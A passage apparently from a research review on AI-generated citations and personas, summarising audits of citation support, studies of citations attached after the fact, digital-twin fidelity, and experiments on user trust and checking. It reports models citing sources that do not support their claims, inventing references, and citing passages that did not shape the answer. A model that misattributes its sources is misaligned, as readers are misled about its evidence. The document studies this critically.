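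Two of the counting rules make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Onweller and colleagues count a claim as unsupported when the judge is uncertain, and they apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the citation wasn't meant to cover.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much research the models could do. With at most two tool calls (searches and similar operations), 78.6% of GPT-5.4's citations supported their claims. That share fell to 45.9% with a limit of ten calls and 16.7% with a limit of 150. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell less, from 80.0% to 57.9%. The rates for working links and relevant topics stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers attribute the decline in support to information overload. If the longer research runs also produced more uncited sentences per citation, the researchers' counting rule would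 account for part of the decline. Either way, a designer can't assume that a persona will cite more accurately because it has retrieved more material.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates two measures that a single support rate can combine. *Citation accuracy* is the share of citations whose source supports the sentence citing it. The rate of *unsupported statements* is the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports, whether or not they have a citation. If an answer makes ten relevant statements, cites two accurately, and leaves the other eight uncited and unsupported by any listed source, its citation accuracy is 100% but 80% of its relevant statements are unsupported.

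In August 2025, GPT-5's deep research mode did well on both measures, with 79.1% citation accuracy and 12.5% of relevant statements unsupported. YouChat's deep research mode had similar accuracy (72.3%), but 74.6% of its relevant statements were unsupported. GPT-5 with ordinary web search had 31.4% accuracy and 58.9% unsupported statements. For Gemini's deep research mode, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give an accuracy of 50.3% in their table and 40.3% in their text. The model that judged support agreed only moderately with human annotators (a correlation of 0.62 on 100 cases), so small differences between systems mean little. The gap between YouChat's two figures is too large to be explained by errors in that model's judgments. A persona that cites sources accurately for only a few of its sentences could likewise seem better supported than it is.

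In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) put 30 questions to nine systems in July 2025 and rated the 1,517 references they received on five criteria, from 1 to 4. The accuracy criterion measures whether the source itself is factually correct, so a high score doesn't show that the source supports the sentence citing it. A flawless encyclopedia article would earn a 4 even if it didn't mention the subject of that sentence. On accuracy, ChatGPT-4o averaged 3.25, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.23, Gemini 2.5 3.19 and Qwen3-235B 2.27.

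Ouyang and Narechania's ratings cover the quality of the source, which Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left out of their test of support. But the ratings mix quality with whether the source exists. A reference that didn't exist got the lowest mark for accuracy and relevance, while Ouyang and Narechania judged its authority from whatever details the system gave. That may be why Qwen3 had the lowest accuracy of the nine but the second-highest authority (3.22), since an invented article in a famous journal looks authoritative.

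Some errors arise when a model combines sources. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open research systems in which several models pass notes to one another, and compared each model's output with the notes it had received. It counted unsupported claims and missing or incomplete citations as errors. In MS-Agent, the model that summarised one web page at a time made errors in 0.9% of sentences, compared with 62.0% for a model in Nvidia's AI-Q that summarised all the pages from a search together. The two systems use different models, which could explain some of the gap. Of the errors in AI-Q's finished reports, 84.7% arose with the model that wrote the final text, and roughly 31% of that model's errors were inventions.

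Sycamore's personas also combine sources. In one session, a persona speaks as a single "I" while citing three interviewees. Hirsch and colleagues raised the share of claims with adequate citations by about five percentage points by telling the final writer to avoid uncited material and replacing the intermediate notes with raw excerpts. This partial remedy should suit such a persona.

### Sources that agree and sources the model used

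A citation can pass all of these audits and still misidentify where a sentence came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* distinguishes a citation that supports an answer from one that influenced it, and reports that up to 57% of citations in its experiment were attached after the fact.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and better controls. In one case they gave the model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

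The planted words drew the citation away for 14.8% of claims on a question set based on Wikipedia and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that other developers had trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better overall.

To isolate the effect of the planted words, Khan and Bhuyan subtract the rate at which the model cites the same passage without them:

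effect = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

Subtracting the rate without planting can reverse a result. In one variant, Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 100% without planting. The earlier experiment had no such control. It also counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared, and Khan and Bhuyan found that these words appear in 60% to 74% of answers even without planting. For these reasons, and because the earlier experiment used a much larger model, its 57% is not comparable with Khan and Bhuyan's 14.8%.

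Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions, but their test shows only that matching words in another passage can lead a model to cite that passage instead. A model that answered from memory and cited the article on Ledger both times would pass. For Ruth, the invented pharmacy customer, the danger is that a model writes a stereotype about older people and then links it to any post containing "login code".

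### Whether the person would have said it

Researchers often call a persona built from one person's data a digital twin. An auditor can test a twin by withholding some of the person's answers from it and comparing them with the twin's own. Joon Sung Park and others ran a large study of this kind in 2024, using language models to conduct the interviews. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) recounts that twins made from those interviews reproduced people's attitudes and behaviour more faithfully than personas given only demographic facts.

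To compare twins with what people had actually said in conversation, Li and colleagues collected 23,536 published interviews with 1,000 public figures. They built each persona from the oldest 80% of the person's interviews and tested it on the newest 20%. The main comparison covered 100 people and 30,355 questions, with GPT-4.1 generating the personas' answers. Three other models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judged how similar each answer was to the real one and whether it contradicted facts from the held-back interviews. The ranges below show the lowest and highest results among the three judges.

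| What GPT-4.1 had to work from | Similarity to the real answer (1 to 5) | Answers that contradict known facts | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's name | 2.21–3.27 | 7.1–19.9% | 85.9% |
| A Wikipedia profile | 2.17–3.31 | 6.3–20.1% | 86.0% |
| 100 relevant interview answers | 2.61–3.52 | 6.3–14.9% | 87.7% |
| 1,000 interview answers in date order | 2.62–3.34 | 5.7–12.4% | 89.3% |

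Interviews help only modestly. With 1,000 of a person's own answers in the prompt, any of which could have been quoted accurately, GPT-4.1 still contradicted known facts about that person in between one in 18 and one in 8 of its answers, depending on the judge.

A quotation records what somebody said in answer to one question on one occasion, while the persona's next opinion is a prediction. Suppose a novelist told an interviewer in 2015, "I never outline." A persona could quote this correctly and then advise a beginner against outlining. But the novelist may think that beginners need an outline, or may have started outlining since. The link to the interview would be accurate, but the interview would not show whether either is true.

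These results probably overstate how faithful personas of ordinary people are. GPT-4.1 did fairly well from a name alone because it had learned about these public figures in training, and it would know nothing about the customers behind Ruth. When Li and colleagues extended three of the methods to all 1,000 people, contradictions became 27% to 40% more frequent. They attributed this to the other 900 having given fewer interviews. That can't be the main reason, because two of the three methods use no interview answers and the third uses 100. More likely, the model knew less about the less famous people. Qin and colleagues' low scores for predicting 188 people's interview answers fit that explanation, though they used a different scale.

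Contradictions were most common on questions about biographical details (roughly 16% to 23%) and rarest on questions about motivations and values (under 3.5%). An answer counts as a contradiction only if it conflicts with an established fact, which a vague or novel opinion seldom does. A persona could therefore express a view the real person never held and not be marked wrong, so the low rate does not show that personas are safest when they give opinions.

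A persona that sounds more like the person is not necessarily more accurate about them. Li and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on individuals' interviews. Compared with putting 100 interview answers in the prompt, training raised the match with the person's personality traits from 74.8% to 77.8%, but it also raised contradictions from 13.8% to 16.6%.

For a persona that offers opinions, a score on held-back answers would be more informative to a reader than another quotation. It would fit well on Truss's proposed provenance card, ideally with a separate score for each topic.

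### What an expert role does to accuracy and citations

An expert role can itself make a model less accurate. Hu and colleagues measured a loss of at least 3.6 points on MMLU, which appeared in all four groups of subjects. On MT-Bench, the largest changes were a drop of 0.65 for coding and a rise of 0.65 for extracting information from text.

This makes the effect of an expert role on citations hard to predict. If the role impairs recall, a persona that cites from memory may invent more references, but if it also helps a model extract information from a text, a persona that answers from retrieved documents may cite them better. None of the citation audits compared a model's answers to the same questions with and without an expert role, so they don't show whether the role improves or worsens citations.

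In a side experiment, Xu and colleagues asked 13 models to judge whether each of 100 references was real, using a prompt that began by calling the model "a rigorous academic fact-checking assistant". Half of the references were valid, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The models averaged 38%, with GPT-5 at 36% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 27%. The average was below chance despite the assigned role, but the experiment didn't test a prompt without the role, so we can't tell whether it lowered the scores.

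A proper test of whether an expert role makes a model's citations less likely to support its claims would not be difficult. Suppose that about half of the citations support their claims without the role, and that the role lowers this share by 3.6 points, as it lowered accuracy on MMLU. The test would need about 3,000 citations with the role and 3,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and somewhat more because failures cluster within answers. For comparison, Onweller and colleagues tested 2,159 links from GPT-5.4 alone.

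## Experiments on trust and on how often people check

A bad citation misleads only people who rely on the sentence beside it. Several experiments have measured how much people trust AI answers with and without references, and how often they check the sources. Participants rated ordinary chatbots or AI search results, and none of the studies used a persona.

### Endorsement, or a chance to check

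There are two main accounts of why a reference might raise trust even in people who never open it. One is social proof, the psychologist Robert Cialdini's term for the tendency to take other people's behaviour as a guide to one's own. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to citations, treating them as a sign that an outside source endorses the answer.

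The other account draws on the philosopher Annette Baier, for whom trusting someone involves not monitoring them. A customer who trusts a mechanic, for example, doesn't stay to watch the repair. Citations give readers a way to monitor a chatbot, and Ding and colleagues predicted that they would raise trust whether or not readers checked them. They also predicted that readers who checked the citations would be less trusting than those who didn't.

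The two accounts differ on whether more citations should help. Five should help more than one if citations work as endorsements, but one may be enough if readers only want to be able to check.

Other research suggests a third possibility, that people take a link as a sign that the AI has done some work. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users, one of whom said of a link that "it makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, studied 20 people using Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made Copilot's answers seem more trustworthy to the participants, but they felt no need to check the citations. This finding is consistent with all three explanations.

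### Ten questions and a numeral

Ding and colleagues ran their experiment in March 2024 with 303 people from Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. Each participant asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own choosing. Software cut each answer to three sentences, and the participant rated their trust in it from 1 to 10. About a third saw no citations, a third saw one and a third saw five. The citations were bare numerals, and participants had to hover over one to see its web address.

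The software produced the "valid" citations by searching Google for the finished answer and taking the top one or five results. ChatGPT had not used these pages, and the researchers did not check whether the pages supported the answer. Other participants got "random" citations, which were web addresses the software had found for earlier participants' questions.

Mean trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Overall, citations raised trust by 0.41 points (about 0.18 standard deviations), a small effect similar to the difference between factual and other questions (0.37 points). The difference between one citation and five could easily be due to chance, which counts against the endorsement account, at least in its simplest form.

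It may be reasonable to trust a factual claim no more when it has five citations than when it has one. But Ruth makes claims about what is typical of customers over seventy, and five customers are better evidence of that than one. If readers respond to Ruth's links as they did to these numerals, they will trust her about as much when she cites one customer as when she cites five.

Participants hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 hovered over one at least once. This included 58% of the people shown five citations per answer and 25% of those shown one. Some may have moved the mouse over a citation by accident, which is more likely when an answer has five numerals than when it has one.

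People who checked more gave lower ratings, as Baier's view implies. But they rated each answer after they had the chance to check it, so checking may have caused their doubt or resulted from it. Contrary to their expectations, Ding and colleagues did not find that people checked less over the ten questions as they grew used to the chatbot, or that people who uncovered a random citation trusted later answers less.

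### Do random citations beat none?

Ding and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that citations raise trust even when they are random. In their main regression, which adjusts for age, education and similar traits, having citations adds 0.394 points to trust and having random ones subtracts 0.268. Random citations therefore rate 0.126 points higher than no citations, but the researchers report no test of this difference across all answers. Given the spread of the ratings, its standard error would be about 0.11 even if every rating were independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

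The only direct comparison they report covers just the answers with random citations that participants checked. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.38). Because checking was associated with lower trust, we can infer little from this about the unchecked answers, which were the great majority.

It is also doubtful that people really trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. The citations looked identical until someone hovered over them, which happened for about one answer in ten. For these checks to lower the overall average by 0.268 points, each one that exposed a random citation would have had to lower trust by about 2.7 points. But answers with checked random citations averaged only 0.6 points below cited answers as a whole.

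More likely, the people who happened to get random citations were somewhat harsher raters. Ding and colleagues' regression treats one person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people, which makes chance differences between people look significant. Let ρ be the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between people. With ten ratings each, the standard errors should be larger by a factor of

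√(1 + 9ρ)

The penalty for random citations remains significant only if ρ is below about 0.16, while the gain from citations in general remains significant up to about 0.44. A value between the two is plausible because people differ a good deal in how they use a ten-point scale, and in that case only the general gain would be significant.

The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. If valid citations add 0.394 points and random ones add 0.126, the average gain should be about 0.28, but the gain in mean ratings is 0.41. The adjustment for personal traits could explain part of the gap, though random assignment should have kept its effect small. The regression's "random" group may also have included some participants who saw no citations, in which case the gain from random citations could be larger than 0.126.

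### The same answers with and without links

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment in March and April 2024, having registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Their 4,927 US participants each read answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, and every group read the same text. One group of 785 saw it with clickable references, and a comparison group of 814 saw it without them. (Among the other groups, marks showing uncertainty lowered trust, and an explanation of how the system works had no effect on average.)

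Participants rated on seven-point scales how much they agreed that each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the bias score and averaged the five ratings. They also asked participants whether they would share the answer with an interested friend.

References raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share by 0.121. The rise in trust is roughly 0.07 standard deviations, less than half of what Ding and colleagues found. According to Li and Aral's regression, there would be less than a one in 1,000 chance of a result this large if references had no effect, but the regression also treats repeated ratings from one person as independent. To avoid this problem, they also reassigned participants to groups at random 500 times. An effect as large appeared in 3.0% of the reassignments for trust and 4.4% for sharing. The effect is probably real,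 but the evidence for it is weaker than the regression suggests.

References raised trust more among people without a college degree and people who worked outside the technology industry, and more among Democrats than Republicans. In their conclusion, Li and Aral also list people with little experience of AI among those whom references sway most, but their results show no significant difference by how often participants used AI.

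The effect also varied by subject and was significant for only three of the nine answers: those on police oversight, jobs replaced by AI, and inflation. The inflation answer was wrong because its advice included raising government spending and cutting taxes, which are measures against deflation. It cited an article on "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References raised trust in this answer even though readers could have spotted the mistake from the article's title. A single answer can't establish a pattern, and references did not significantly raise trust in the other faulty answer, on vaccines.

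To test whether validity matters, Li and Aral replaced one link with a bad one in each of the other seven answers. Five of the new links were broken, and two opened irrelevant pages. Each participant in the reference group saw three of these answers with the bad link and four with the original. Trust was 0.021 points lower with a bad link (95% interval roughly −0.05 to +0.01), and willingness to share was 0.008 points lower. Neither difference was significant, and Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust whether or not they are valid.

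This is good evidence that a single broken link reduces trust only slightly. No participant saw an answer whose references were all invented, so the evidence about that case is much weaker. For irrelevant pages alone, the interval runs from about −0.14 to +0.12, so an irrelevant link could cancel the gain from references without this experiment detecting it.

### Why the two studies differ on validity

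Ding and colleagues report that people trusted random citations less than valid ones, while Li and Aral found no such difference. The results could differ simply because the people shown random citations in Ding and colleagues' study happened to be harsher raters. Li and Aral's comparison doesn't have this weakness, because each person rated answers of both kinds.

If the difference is real, the designs suggest several reasons. Ding and colleagues made every citation random, whereas Li and Aral changed one link per answer. Ding and colleagues' participants could discover a random citation by moving the mouse, but Li and Aral's had to click a link to find out that it was broken. People who had asked their own questions may also have been better able to notice that an address had nothing to do with what they asked.

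In both studies, a bad reference could affect only those who noticed it. Suppose one in ten of Li and Aral's participants did. Their data are consistent with an average loss of up to about 0.05 points, which would be a loss of up to about half a point among those who noticed, about five times the gain from references. An average close to zero therefore doesn't show that people are indifferent to whether a reference is valid, since few of them may have noticed.

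### How often people look

Two other studies recorded what people did with references. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), 394 people questioned an AI search tool about a controversial topic and wrote a short essay. Some saw no sources, and the rest saw them in one of four layouts. Ouyang and Narechania, who rated the quality of nine systems' references, also observed 12 undergraduates using those systems. They asked the students to judge whether each answer was accurate and let them decide whether to use the references.

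| Study | What counts as a check | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Hovering, which reveals the address | 9.8% of cited answers |
| Li and Aral | Extra clicks on a page that has references | 0.33 per answer |
| He and Liu | Clicking on a source | 0.32 to 0.85 per person, over four or five answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Hovering or clicking | Below 25% on all nine systems; highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking |

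These figures are not directly comparable. Li and Aral counted every click on the page, so 0.33 equals the number of links opened only if every extra click opened a link. Ouyang and Narechania do not specify whether their rates are shares of answers or of references. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average, so a click rate of 12% would mean about one click per answer if it is a share of references, or about one for every eight answers if it is a share of answers.

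Participants in He and Liu's study hovered an average of 26.7 times each when source details appeared below every answer, but 3.8 times when they had to expand a list to see them. They clicked least, 0.32 times each, in the layout where hovering brought up a preview, perhaps because the preview satisfied them. A preview can show that a source is irrelevant, but it is unlikely to show that an on-topic source fails to support the claim. That second fault was by far the most common in Onweller and colleagues' audit of GPT-5.4's citations.

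None of the four layouts He and Liu tested significantly changed how credible people found the answers, compared with showing no sources. But they had only about 80 people per layout, so they would usually have missed an effect as small as those found by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral.

The undergraduates mostly rated their satisfaction with the systems above 4 out of 5. This held even for Qwen, whose references had the lowest accuracy score of the nine systems. Ouyang and Narechania suggest that the students accepted the answers because these sounded plausible. The students could also have known some of the answers already (one question asked why leaves change colour in the fall), and satisfied users may still have doubts.

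People say they check answers more often than these records might suggest. In a May 2025 survey by Warren and colleagues of 1,000 US adults who use AI at least monthly, 94.7% said they verify answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never do, and 1.4% said they always do. The survey and the records can both be right, because someone who checks one answer in ten does verify some of the time. Respondents' most common method was to look for more information online, which a count of clicks on references would miss.

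In the earlier worked example, references led users to accept fewer unsound suggestions only if more than one user in six checked. Ding and colleagues' participants checked less often than that, as did He and Liu's in most layouts. None of these experiments measured acceptance, so the real threshold is unknown.

### Trust in right and wrong answers

A trust rating does not measure how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones. If references raise trust in both by 0.4 points, readers have not become better at this. Ding and colleagues could not test whether references affected trust in right and wrong answers differently, because they did not record which of the chatbot's answers were correct.

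Warren and colleagues varied whether a chatbot's answer was correct in an experiment with 5,151 US adults in June 2025. Each participant studied a screenshot of one answer for at least 30 seconds. The question was how to care for a snake plant, how fast a block accelerates, or how much labetalol (a drug for high blood pressure) to take. The errors in the wrong answers were watering the plant every day, multiplying force by mass instead of dividing, and starting labetalol at 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg. Some participants saw source icons below the answer, while others saw a statement of the chatbot's confidence or no indicator.

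Participants trusted the right answers more than the wrong ones by 0.084 standard deviations. Ignoring ties, a person who saw a right answer would give a higher trust rating than a person who saw a wrong one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After the researchers revealed which answers were right, the figure was about 91%.

Source icons did not significantly raise trust compared with no indicator. But those two groups together had only about 1,000 participants, so the experiment could have missed an effect as small as Li and Aral's. Warren and colleagues report no test of whether the icons widened the gap in trust between right and wrong answers. Participants saw screenshots and could not click on anything, so the experiment shows only how people respond to seeing a source.

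## Experiments on whether references help people catch errors

Trust ratings don't show whether references help people catch errors. Two experiments recorded which right and wrong answers people accepted, in enough detail to calculate how well they told the two apart. Several others recorded how people handled evidence but didn't score the errors they caught. None of these experiments used a persona.

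### Hard questions with real sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, with two possible answers per question. One asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (the true share is about 48%). A fictional assistant called Theta answered every question, and participants did not know that it was right only half the time. Each participant saw right and wrong answers in four forms: alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, and with both.

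The researchers had ChatGPT write the explanations by asking it why each given answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine. All were real and relevant, and the pages tended to be accurate, so a link beside a wrong answer usually led to evidence against it. Everyday citations are less helpful. In Onweller and colleagues' audit, about half of GPT-5.4's citations didn't support their claims, and a claim can be true even if its citation is bad.

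In this table, a participant accepts an answer if their own final answer matches it. The times are averages over right and wrong answers.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 58 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 64 seconds |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points | 79 seconds |
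| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points | 82 seconds |

Discrimination is negative in the first two rows because Kim and colleagues chose hard questions, keeping only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Suppose 40% of people would get a question right unaided. If everyone ignored Theta, they would match its right answers 40% of the time and its wrong answers 60%, for a discrimination of −20 points. We can therefore learn little from the low starting point about how people treat chatbots in general, and more from the differences between rows.

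Sources improved discrimination by 16.2 points without an explanation and by 7.6 points with one. Without explanations, sources led participants to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Averaged over both cases, participants with sources got about 6 percentage points more questions right and spent about 20 seconds longer on each. That is one more right answer for every 17 questions, with five and a half minutes of extra work over those 17.

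Some of the rise for right answers may come from the experiment's design. Each person saw some answers with links and some without, so a missing list of sources could look suspicious. In their comments, 29 participants said they had rejected answers for lacking sources. People who use a chatbot that never gives sources would not see this contrast.

### How an explanation competes with a source

When an explanation appeared beside the sources, people accepted more right answers (79.9% against 73.4%), but also more wrong ones (76.9% against 68.2%). This may be because readers were satisfied with the explanation and didn't open the sources. When the answer was wrong, 27.9% of participants opened at least one source if there was no explanation, compared with 22.1% if there was one. Across all answers, the drop in participants opening sources was only marginally significant.

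This drop is too small to be the main reason that acceptance of wrong answers rose by nearly nine percentage points. People who opened a source accepted wrong answers about 13 points less often than people who didn't, so if 6% fewer people open one, acceptance should rise by less than one point. Most of the effect must come from the explanation itself, which gives people reasons to accept the wrong answer if they never look at the evidence, and perhaps even if they do.

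Participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and their ratings fit this account. Without sources, explanations averaged 5.51 for wrong answers and 5.52 for right ones. People evidently could not tell a sound argument from an unsound one by reading it, which is understandable, since the same model wrote both in the same style.

Participants accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted the answer (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, or about half. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations were contradictory, so the gap may partly reflect those three questions. Still, it suggests that people can notice a mismatch when they see both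 parts of it.

Kim and colleagues found no significant evidence that explanations change how much sources help. The difference between 16.2 and 7.6 points has a standard error of roughly 7 points, so it could be due to chance. However, other research suggests the difference may be real. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), people judged factual claims and an AI system's verdicts on them, and could easily inspect the evidence. They used the evidence less often when the system also explained itself in ordinary language. They returned to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed, but a fluent, wrong explanation would not prompt them to do so.

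Explanations may still be worth keeping, because they lead people to accept more answers, and that would have helped more if Theta had been right more often. At the rates in the table, sources with an explanation produce more correct answers than sources alone once the assistant is right more than 57% of the time. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, participants would get 74% of questions right with both and 69% with sources alone, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer. People might well accept more from an assistant they knew to be good, but the calculation shows how many correct answers they could lose if references mainly make them doubt it.

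### What opening a source achieved

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers that had sources. Overall, participants opened a source for 26% of the answers that had them.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sources offered | 72.7% | 80.5% | −7.8 points |
| Sources offered but not opened | 74.8% | 75.8% | −1.0 points |
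| At least one source opened | 81.7% | 63.0% | +18.7 points |

People who opened a source answered 60.1% of questions correctly, compared with 49.2% for those who did not, and took about a minute longer (2.11 minutes against 1.08). Participants chose whether to click, so more careful people may have clicked more often, and they might have done better even without the links.

These results provide measured values to replace the invented ones in the earlier worked example. That example assumed that merely seeing a reference raised acceptance of unsound suggestions from 70% to 80%. In these results, people who were offered sources but didn't open them accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than people who were offered none. If that holds elsewhere, any checking is a gain. It may not hold, because the people who left the links unopened were not a random sample either.

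In the worked example, people who checked the references accepted only 20% of unsound suggestions. Here, they accepted 63% of wrong answers, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. If 63% replaces 20% in the worked example, references reduce the number of errors accepted only if nearly three in five users check them, up from one in six.

Finding the error evidently takes much more than opening a page. The sources shown with the right answer about Brazil included a page on Brazil and a table of South American populations. To check the claim, a reader had to find one number on each and divide one by the other. Some participants probably opened one link, saw that it was on topic and went back.

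Kim and colleagues had earlier watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer similar questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people kept the wrong answer in nine of them. One participant asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and the participant discovered this only after looking at sources. When sources were available, people checked them 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. Having a researcher on the call may have made them more diligent.

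### When everyone reads the evidence

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested which form of evidence works best for people who do look at it. They showed 162 US adults answers that an AI tool had supposedly extracted from three articles about protecting threatened animals. Each participant judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% were wrong. For example, an answer might place a Scottish study in "Alberta, Canada".

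One group could open the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording. A third saw an explanation written by a language model. The researchers dropped articles for which a participant had not opened the evidence. In the groups with paragraphs or explanations, they kept an article only if the participant had opened the evidence for at least four of the five answers. The results therefore show how useful evidence is to people who read it, but not how many people would read it.

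The three groups were about equally accurate: 85.7% with the full article, 83.1% with paragraphs and 80.8% with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. But they accepted very different shares of the answers, at 71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5%. From accuracy and overall acceptance, it is possible to work out how often each group accepted right and wrong answers. If *r* and *w* are those two rates and exactly 30% of answers are wrong, then

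accuracy = 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *w*)

acceptance = 0.7*r* + 0.3*w*

Solving for *r* and *w* gives these estimates for 100 typical answers, of which 70 are right and 30 wrong:

| Evidence | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Discrimination | Time for 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 8 | 6 | 65 points | 76 minutes |
| Three paragraphs | 6 | 11 | 65 points | 55 minutes |
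| Model's explanation | 18 | 1 | 39 points | 42 minutes |

Readers of the explanations missed about three times as many errors as readers of the paragraphs. The difference hardly shows in overall accuracy because most answers were right, and readers of the explanations almost never rejected a right answer. A designer who measured only overall accuracy could therefore choose the explanations, which were also the fastest option. Readers of the explanations also trusted the tool more, rating their trust at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the full article and 4.3 for the paragraphs.

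These explanations were unusually one-sided. Irons and colleagues prompted the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", whether or not the answer was correct, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Some replies included objections to wrong answers anyway, and the researchers kept them. The experiment is therefore a strong warning against presenting one-sided arguments as checks. Explanations that gave both sides, or only pointed to evidence, might do less harm.

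Participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well with three paragraphs as with the full article, and took 28% less time. However, they rejected an estimated 16% of right answers with the paragraphs, compared with 9% with the full article. They may have rejected an answer when the paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm it.

Short evidence worked best for short answers, such as locations and technologies, though the kind of evidence made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal or a study's main finding, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They also scored higher than people with paragraphs, but the difference was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08). A summary can be wrong because of something it leaves out, and three paragraphs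 chosen because they resemble the summary may leave out the same thing.

Discrimination was far higher here than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but the tasks were very different. These participants only had to compare an answer with a text, and many of the errors were obvious once they did. Kim and colleagues' participants were trying to answer a trivia question, and the wrong answer often agreed with what they already believed.

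### More detail and the same draft

Matching each claim with its own evidence and showing what is missing might help readers more than short passages do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about scientific papers. It splits both the papers and the model's answers into single claims and matches them, so readers can see which of an answer's claims have support, which have none, and which of the papers' claims the answer leaves out.

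Twenty-six NASA researchers edited two drafts, each about 300 words long, that a model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They were advised to spend about 20 minutes on each. They could question a chatbot that used PaperTrail while editing one draft, and a chatbot whose citations opened the quoted passage while editing the other. The order varied between participants.

Trust in the language model was lower with PaperTrail, at 3.68 out of 7 compared with 4.22. The researchers kept as much of the model's draft as before, though. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured this by counting the words each person added, removed or replaced:

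text kept = 1 − (number of word edits) / (word count of the longer version)

The count ignores common words such as "the" and treats different forms of a word as the same. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

We can't tell from this measure whether people caught errors. Correcting a crew of 36 to a crew of 50 barely changes the score, while deleting an accurate paragraph changes it a lot. The researchers also had to carry any doubts over to a separate draft, because PaperTrail checked the chatbot's answers and not the text they were editing. The lack of a difference in editing is therefore weak evidence that claim-by-claim checking is useless.

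The PaperTrail experiment is better evidence that doubt alone doesn't make people act. More than half the participants mentioned the time limit, and some found the system very slow. One wrote that the limit made them rely on the AI more and check less. Participants also rated PaperTrail as less usable than ordinary citations (4.48 against 5.05 out of 7), and one called it "cluttered" on a small laptop screen. With ordinary citations, people who trusted the model more also kept more of its text (a correlation of 0.57). With PaperTrail the correlation was only 0.06, so what people did depended on something other than trust, quite possibly how much time they had left.

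### Marks that readers take in at a glance

A label or colour takes much less effort than a list of claims. It helps only if it carries information about whether the text is right, and readers can't tell whether it does by looking at it.

Warren and colleagues had participants rate screenshots of right and wrong chatbot answers. They also tested marks of high or low confidence, which they assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. People rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.77 out of 5 and wrong answers at 3.62. They rated answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. The uninformative marks therefore affected ratings as much as whether the answer was right.

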